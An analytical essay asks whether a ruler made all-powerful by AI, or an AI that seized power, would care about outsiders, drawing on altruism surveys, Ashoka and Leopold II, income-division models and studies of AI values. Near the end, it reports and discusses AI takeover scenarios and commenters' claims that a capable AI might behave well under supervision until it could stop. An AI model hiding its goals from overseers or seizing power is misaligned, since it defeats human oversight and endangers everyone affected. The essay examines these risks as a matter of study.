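In the 60-country survey, people gave a foreigner about $375 of every $1,000, but they could not keep any of the money themselves. Governments can keep what they don't give, and the amount they give implies a much smaller altruism weight. Suppose a typical citizen of a donor country has 50 times the income of an aid recipient. If welfare grows with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar does 50 times as much good for the recipient. A government that still declines to send another dollar values the foreigner's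 welfare at no more than a fiftieth of a citizen's. If it believes aid is only a fifth as effective as handing over cash, the limit rises to a tenth. These figures are rough, and officials may think they have a special duty to the taxpayers whose money it is. But the figures suggest that democratic governments give foreigners little weight when helping them requires a sacrifice, even though living under democracy may make citizens slightly more universalist.

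Where aid goes also depends partly on who controls it after it arrives. Cruzatti, Bjornskov and colleagues (2024), in *Geography Development and Power*, cite evidence that African leaders diverted Chinese aid to their home regions. China largely lets the receiving government choose the projects. The same research found no such pattern for aid from the World Bank, which supervises its projects more closely.

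### Ashoka and Leopold II

Modern presidents, even autocrats, have to worry about rivals, donors and neighbors. A few rulers in history faced much weaker constraints, at least in how they treated some of their subjects. Two of them show how differently such rulers can behave. They are famous because they were extreme, so their cases can't show how often an unconstrained ruler would turn out like either one.

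Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent from about 268 to 232 BCE. Early in his reign, he conquered Kalinga, a state on the east coast. In an edict carved on rocks around the empire, he wrote that the war killed 100,000 people, that his army deported 150,000 more, and that he felt deep remorse. He declared that he now preferred to win people over by moral example.

Other edicts describe what he did next. He arranged medical treatment for people and animals, in his own lands and in those of his neighbors, including the Greek king Antiochus. He planted medicinal herbs where none grew and had wells dug along the roads for people and animals. His kitchens had once killed huge numbers of animals every day for curry. He reduced this to two peacocks and sometimes a deer, and promised to stop killing those as well. A later edict protected a long list of species, including bats, tortoises and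 squirrels, and banned burning forests without good reason. He also urged his subjects to respect one another's religions, and wrote that all people were his children.

The edicts are Ashoka's own account, and little independent evidence survives of how well officials carried them out. He also kept Kalinga, retained the death penalty, and warned the forest peoples on his borders that he still had the power to punish them despite his remorse. The edict that expresses this remorse does not appear on the rocks in Kalinga, where he put up other messages. Even so, it is hard to explain care for foreigners' cattle as a way of staying in power. Ashoka seems to have had an unusually wide moral circle, but it did not stop him from conquering Kalinga, and by his own account his remorse came afterward.

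Leopold II ruled two countries under very different constraints. In Belgium, where he reigned from 1865 to 1909, he had to work with an elected parliament. During his reign, the country restricted child labor and extended the vote to all adult men, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. In 1885, other governments also recognized him as the personal ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium, and no parliament had any say in how he governed it.

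Leopold claimed most of the land for the state, and agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until the men delivered their quotas, and burned villages that resisted. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each bullet a soldier had fired, as proof that he had not wasted it on hunting, and some soldiers cut hands from living people to make up the number. Nobody had taken a reliable census beforehand, and estimates of the fall in population from killing, hunger, disease and fewer births range from about one million to ten million or more.

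Leopold spent much of the profit on monuments and public buildings in Belgium, an extreme case of favoring one's own. He wanted rubber and money, and his near-total indifference to the Congolese people who produced them was enough to cause their suffering. Nothing suggests that he wanted them to suffer for its own sake, and he never visited the Congo. When missionaries, journalists and the British consul Roger Casement exposed the system, he denied the reports and paid for propaganda against his critics. Foreign and domestic pressure led Belgium to take over the territory in 1908. Before the handover, his staff spent about a week burning the Congo state's records.

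## Whether a ruler's ordinary human values would protect outsiders

Leopold mistreated the Congolese because he wanted rubber and could not get it without their labor. A ruler whose AI systems did all the work would not need anyone's labor and could make every stranger on Earth comfortable while giving up very little. Whether he did so would depend almost entirely on how much he cared about them. People who think such a ruler would be tolerable mostly rely on shared human values, but those values include favoritism toward one's own group.

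### The argument from shared values

In the Forethought article comparing human and AI takeovers, Davidson expects AI systems to have better values than people on average. Developers can reward AI systems for kindness and monitor their behavior, while evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness. Because average people and AI systems don't seize the world, Davidson compares only those that would. We know a fair amount about human values, which may not vary much, but far less about what a future AI system might want.

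A made-up example shows how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, and scores follow bell curves. AI systems average 60, people average 50, and only those below 40 seize power. If the standard deviation is 10 for people and 30 for AI systems, the people who seize power average about 35 and the AI systems that do average about 22. The AI systems that seize power therefore have worse values than the people who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

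Davidson qualifies this argument by noting that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the system obedient, and the system might still have fairly good values, whereas a human takeover would probably be the work of someone unusually self-obsessed. People also sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI system.

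Shared values may also fail to protect outsiders because a ruler may want happiness, love and friendship as much as anyone does, but mainly for himself and his own people. Leopold and the villagers of the Congo presumably enjoyed many of the same things, but this did not protect the villagers from him.

Readers of Forethought's article debated a more extreme version of this on LessWrong, an online forum. One commenter wrote that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI system with unpredictable goals might well cause extinction. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test the claim. This commenter argued that Hitler tried to protect his inner circle while murdering other groups, but he also needed its cooperation, and that he might plausibly have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he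 liked better. The first commenter answered that the survivors might still build a better world, whereas extinction is permanent.

The first commenter also argued that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, such as love, respect, or proving somebody wrong. On this view, a ruler with such desires would keep people around. The second thought that AI companions might satisfy the ruler just as well. Even if they didn't, a few thousand admirers probably would, so these desires offer little protection to the other eight billion people. Both commenters accepted that a ruler might enjoy having everyone cower in fear.

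### Dividing the world's income

"Caring less about outsiders" can mean several things, which a simple illustrative model can separate. Suppose a ruler divides $100 trillion a year, somewhat less than the world now produces, between one million insiders and eight billion strangers. He gives insiders a weight of 1 and strangers a weight of 0.1, and keeps nothing for himself.

If the benefit of income grows with its logarithm, the formula from the 60-country survey applies, and the ruler divides the money in proportion to the weights. Suppose first that he gives each stranger a weight of 0.1. The insiders' weights total 1 million and the strangers' total 800 million, so strangers together receive 800/801 of the money, or 99.9 percent, but each stranger gets a tenth of what an insider gets.

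Now suppose he thinks of insiders as one group and strangers as another, and gives the groups weights of 1 and 0.1. Strangers then receive 0.1/1.1 of the money, or about 9 percent.

| How the ruler counts strangers | Strangers' total share | Each stranger gets | Each insider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each stranger, logarithmic | 99.9% | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.1 for all strangers as one group, logarithmic | 9% | $1,100 | $91 million |
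| 0.1, and every dollar does equal good | 0% | $0 | $100 million |
| No weight | 0% | $0 | $100 million |

As with the $1,000 question, any weight below 1 in the third row leaves strangers with nothing, no matter how rich the insiders already are. The last two rows have the same result for now, but they would differ if the ruler could help strangers with almost no sacrifice.

The second row also depends on how the ruler divides people into groups. If he thought of strangers as 200 nations and gave each nation a weight of 0.1, they would receive 95 percent of the money instead of 9 percent. Thinking of foreigners as a single group, "the rest of the world", could therefore affect their share more than a fairly large change in the weight.

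The first two rows are too optimistic in one respect because the logarithm falls without limit as income approaches zero. This means a ruler who gives strangers any weight at all will never leave them with nothing, though real people sometimes do. We can allow for this by supposing that an income of *x* dollars does an amount of good equal to ln(1 + *x*/1,000). A ruler who gives each stranger a weight of 0.001 then gives them nothing until every insider has $999,000 a year. Enough wealth can therefore lead a ruler to help strangers even if he gives them very little weight, but not if he gives them none.

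### Whether people count strangers one by one

The first two rows differ only in whether the ruler's concern grows with the number of people. Research on donations suggests that concern usually grows very little. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The researchers also told people that even the largest number was only about 2 percent of the birds, which may have made all three numbers sound unimportant.

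People do something similar with human lives. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and about 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants valued each life about a tenth as much in the larger population, apparently because they were thinking about the proportion saved. In 2007, Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people gave about twice as much after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

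People give more weight to the number of lives at stake when they compare numbers directly. In the Moral Machine, an online game in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare, saving more lives was one of the strongest preferences worldwide. The adults in the sinking-boat study were also much more willing to abandon a human for 100 dogs than for one. But these choices involve small numbers that people can picture, while dividing the world's income involves numbers too large to picture. The $1,000 question can't show whether numbers would matter in that case either, because it always compares one stranger with one other person.

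How much rich people give away is probably better evidence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that would earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that return. By the logarithmic formula, someone who gives 6 percent treats everyone else combined as one person with a weight of about 0.06.

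If billionaires instead count strangers one by one, the weights are tiny. Someone with $1 billion would earn $50 million a year and keep $47 million. An extra dollar would do about 47,000 times as much good for a person living on $1,000 a year, so a billionaire who declines to give it values that person's welfare at no more than about a 47,000th of his own. This figure is too low for those who plan to give their fortunes away later or doubt that charities use money well. But these reasons would have to be very strong to raise the weight anywhere near 0.1.

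The second row of the table therefore seems much more realistic than the first. Strangers could still be well off in that case, because AI might greatly increase the world's output. If output rose a thousandfold and the ruler kept the same proportions, each stranger would have about $1.1 million a year.

### When more wealth doesn't help

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a general argument of this kind. People run out of ways to spend money on themselves sooner than they run out of ways to help others, so an extremely rich person with even a weak wish to do good should eventually spend most of the money on it. They think the argument has some force but point out that selfish desires don't always run out. Someone might want to live twice as long, have twice as many copies of himself, collect more galaxies, as others collect coins, or build a bigger monument than a rival. A ruler with such desires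 fits the third row of the table, and strangers would get nothing from him however rich he became.

Some LessWrong commenters found this unlikely. One argued that power seekers care about their surroundings but rarely about distant galaxies, so most of the universe might go well even if the region near the ruler did not. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send out machines to collect all the energy within reach, leaving none for anyone else. Most people today probably don't have desires like that. But few people have been able to act on them, and a ruler's AI systems could suggest uses for a galaxy that nobody has thought of yet.

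The model also treats strangers only as recipients and leaves out any benefit that the ruler's people might get from using them. Suppose that eating a chicken gives an insider 1 unit of pleasure and that farming the bird causes it 20 units of suffering. A ruler will forbid the farming only if he gives the bird a weight above 0.05. Making the insider richer doesn't change this, because the meal is as pleasant as before. In practice, people have eaten more meat as they grew richer.

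Wealth could still help indirectly, by paying for better farms or for meat grown without animals. If eating a real chicken gave only 0.01 units more pleasure than eating a substitute, a weight of just over 0.0005 would be enough to protect the chicken. A ruler who gave chickens no weight would have no reason to protect them, and one who valued traditional farming for its own sake might keep it anyway.

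If people ever build AI systems that can suffer, those systems could be worse off than chickens, because the wealth would come from their work. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could design digital minds that never complain, and perhaps even enjoy a kind of servitude that is still bad for them. Unlike enslaved people, a mind built to be content would not resist.

A ruler might also want human outsiders as worshippers, converts, or enemies to humiliate, and no amount of wealth would replace them. Machines could make the rubber Leopold wanted, but they can't easily fill these roles unless the ruler is satisfied with AI versions.

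### Why several rulers might share more than one

Strangers could do better under many rulers than under one, even if all the rulers cared equally little about them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explains this with a model of a good that everyone values slightly. Suppose each ruler values a dollar spent on strangers a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on his own projects. A single ruler spends nothing on strangers, because he would give up a dollar's worth of value to gain a tenth of a cent's worth. But if many rulers agree to contribute a dollar each, each ruler still gives up only one dollar's worth and gains a tenth of a cent's worth from every dollar contributed, so the deal makes them all better off if there are more than 1,000 of them.

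The deal works only if the rulers can bind each other to it and care about the same strangers. Favoritism can interfere with the second condition. In an example adapted from the same piece, ten rulers each value a dollar spent on their own nation at 80 cents and a dollar spent on humanity at 11 cents. If they come from ten different nations, their best deal is to fund humanity together, because each ruler gains $1.10 (10 × $0.11) for each dollar he contributes. If they come in pairs from five nations, each pair does better by funding its own nation, because each ruler then gains $1.60 (2 × $0.80). A small group that seized power together would probably share a nationality, a company or an ideology, so it might spend generously on its own people and nothing on others.

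Forethought suggests that, judged only by such effects, the best number of powerful people would be between 10,000 and a million. It acknowledges that this figure depends heavily on guesses, including what share of people would both devote most of their resources to doing good and be right about what is good. It puts that share anywhere from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. If the share is close to 1 in a million, a single ruler would almost certainly not be such a person.

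### The kind of person who seizes power

A typical person's altruism weights may be a poor guide to a ruler's. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that people with four "dark" traits often rise to power. The traits are Machiavellianism (manipulating others and caring little about morality), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. Most people have some of these traits to a small degree, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with people like Stalin, who gave detailed instructions for torture, and Hitler, who had a film made of the executions of men who had tried to kill him and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched it repeatedly.

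These traits may help people gain power as well as make them want it. Where politics is violent, anyone reluctant to betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage. People with these traits also seem to care less about outsiders. Althaus and Baumann cite studies in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted racist attitudes, and psychopathic traits predicted opposition to animal rights. People with dark traits were also more likely to want some groups to dominate others. US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

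This evidence has weaknesses that Althaus and Baumann mostly point out themselves. Historians may notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. Extremist ideologies have probably had a much bigger effect on history than any leader's personality, although cruel people may be drawn to them. Some people who ruled with few checks, such as Marcus Aurelius, appear to have been fairly benevolent. Most of the correlations come from questionnaires given to ordinary people rather than rulers.

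Davidson replies that many people with dark traits do harm because it is useful to them, and a ruler who already had everything would have less use for it. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours makes a similar point in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*. Dictators restrict speech and torture dissidents partly to stay in power, so one who could never lose power would have less reason to. It adds that he might even have taken over reluctantly, to stop a reckless race to build unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours finds neither point especially convincing, because a secure ruler also loses his practical reasons to treat people well and could still act from spite or fanaticism.

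Security and wealth therefore make a ruler's behavior depend more on what he wants. If he cares even a little about strangers, they should benefit. If he is a sadist, he wants some of them to suffer, and his wealth makes it easier for him to hurt them. Even a small chance of such a ruler matters a lot, because he could cause far more suffering than an indifferent one. The experiments on paying to harm outsiders suggest that few ordinary people are sadists, but they can't show how common sadists are among people who try to seize power.

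### Whether a ruler would change his mind

A ruler who begins with narrow sympathies might widen them later, since he would have plenty of time and AI advisers better informed than any philosopher. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of readers of drafts of their Forethought essay thought that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and achieving most of that value.

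Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with this view. People with very different outlooks agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them and has to decide what to use them for. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten meters but far apart after 100 miles.

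The argument doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people avoid learning it, or learn it and don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different feelings and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same moral views.

A ruler also has to want his mind changed. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. You may suspect that after many years of thought you could no longer justify putting your partner ahead of a stranger, but still buy the present. A ruler could likewise keep favoring his nation even if he suspected that long reflection would undermine his reasons for doing so.

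A lone ruler might also hear few objections because, as Forethought points out, the people around him would depend on him and be afraid to argue. Forethought expects reflection to improve most as the number of rulers rises from one to somewhere between 10 and 100, as long as they spend time with each other instead of retreating among their own followers and AI systems that flatter them.

Reflection would probably help most with mistakes of fact. A ruler who thinks that chickens feel nothing, or that a minority is plotting against him, could learn otherwise if he asked an honest adviser. Reflection seems less likely to change a ruler who knows the facts and thinks that his own people come first. Most people in the 60-country survey who favored insiders seemed to think it was right, and deliberation strengthened the preference for humans in Caviola and Capraro's experiments. Nobody could make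 a ruler reflect on whether he should favor his own people, even though he might have centuries to do so.

### Widening the moral circle first

In a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jacy Reese (now Jacy Reese Anthis), a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, argued for giving priority to widening people's moral circles over research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Successful alignment leaves humans in control, so the outcome depends on what those humans want. If they ignore the suffering of digital minds as they mostly ignore that of chickens, a well-aligned AI system would help them cause it on an enormous scale. Reese also thought that one more person could achieve more by working on moral circles, because fewer people were doing so.

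One objection is that people should secure control of AI first and widen their moral concern later. If they lose control, they may never get another chance to improve their values, but if they keep it, they have centuries to do so. This argument is good if power stays widely spread, but weaker if one person takes over soon. 80,000 Hours warns that AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death, and that strikes and uprisings would achieve little once machines did all the work and fighting. It asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

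But a sudden takeover is also a problem for Reese's approach. A campaign that raised the public's average concern for animals would have little effect on the future if one unusual person ended up deciding it. The campaign might still influence the people who decide what values to train into AI systems, or the ruler himself through the culture he grew up in. Efforts to stop anyone from taking over would protect outsiders more directly. The evidence that anyone can widen moral circles on purpose is also weak so far, since the exercises about future generations had only small effects.

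### Whether AI systems care more widely

Davidson's preference for an AI takeover depends on AI systems being kinder than people, and today's systems do seem kind in conversation. A reader of Forethought's article collected early experiments in which language models played the same sorts of games as people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for humans. In another game, groups of agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to help one another over several generations, while groups running OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped helping altogether. The reader added that the models had no money to lose by being generous. People who rate their concern for foreigners in a questionnaire also have no money at stake.

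Language models can pick up favoritism from the human writing they learn from. In a study published in *Nature Computational Science* around the start of 2025, Tiancheng Hu, Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are." The "we" sentences were more often positive and the "they" sentences more often negative, much as in human writing. Nearly all the models with only basic training on text showed this bias, but only some of those trained further to be helpful did. Developers can evidently reduce favoritism in what a model writes, but completing a sentence is very different from dividing resources, and a model has no obvious ingroup of its own.

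A 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues came closer to measuring altruism weights. They gave models a long series of choices between outcomes and worked out which values best explained the answers. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, an unequal weighting that did not favor the United States, where its developer is based. The model had to choose between short descriptions, so the ratio may partly reflect their wording.

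AI models respond to questions about animals much as people do. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and two colleagues found that models usually recognized speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. On questionnaires, the models were slightly less speciesist than people, yet they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. They often made excuses for harming farm animals but refused to do so for other animals. If such a model took over the world, we would have little reason to expect it to treat chickens better than a human ruler would.

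Several LessWrong commenters on Forethought's article doubted that tests like these could predict what an AI ruler would do. They argued that developers increasingly train AI systems by rewarding success at tasks, which can produce goals that nobody intended, and that a capable system with almost any goal would behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Davidson thinks developers can monitor training closely enough to instill mostly good values, but agrees that rewards for finishing tasks could produce systems that make little of value to humans. The commenters are right that good behavior under supervision is weak evidence about behavior without it, though this is equally true of human politicians.

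Companies can also write broader concern into a model's instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, includes the welfare of non-human beings among the things Claude should weigh. Under it, Claude should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. But for now, the constitution generally puts support for appropriate human oversight ahead of Claude's own ethical judgment when the two conflict, because Anthropic might have given the model flawed values without realizing it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that how such a system treats outsiders still depends a good deal on the people overseeing it. A ruler could also train a system without such rules, and it would treat outsiders however he told it to.
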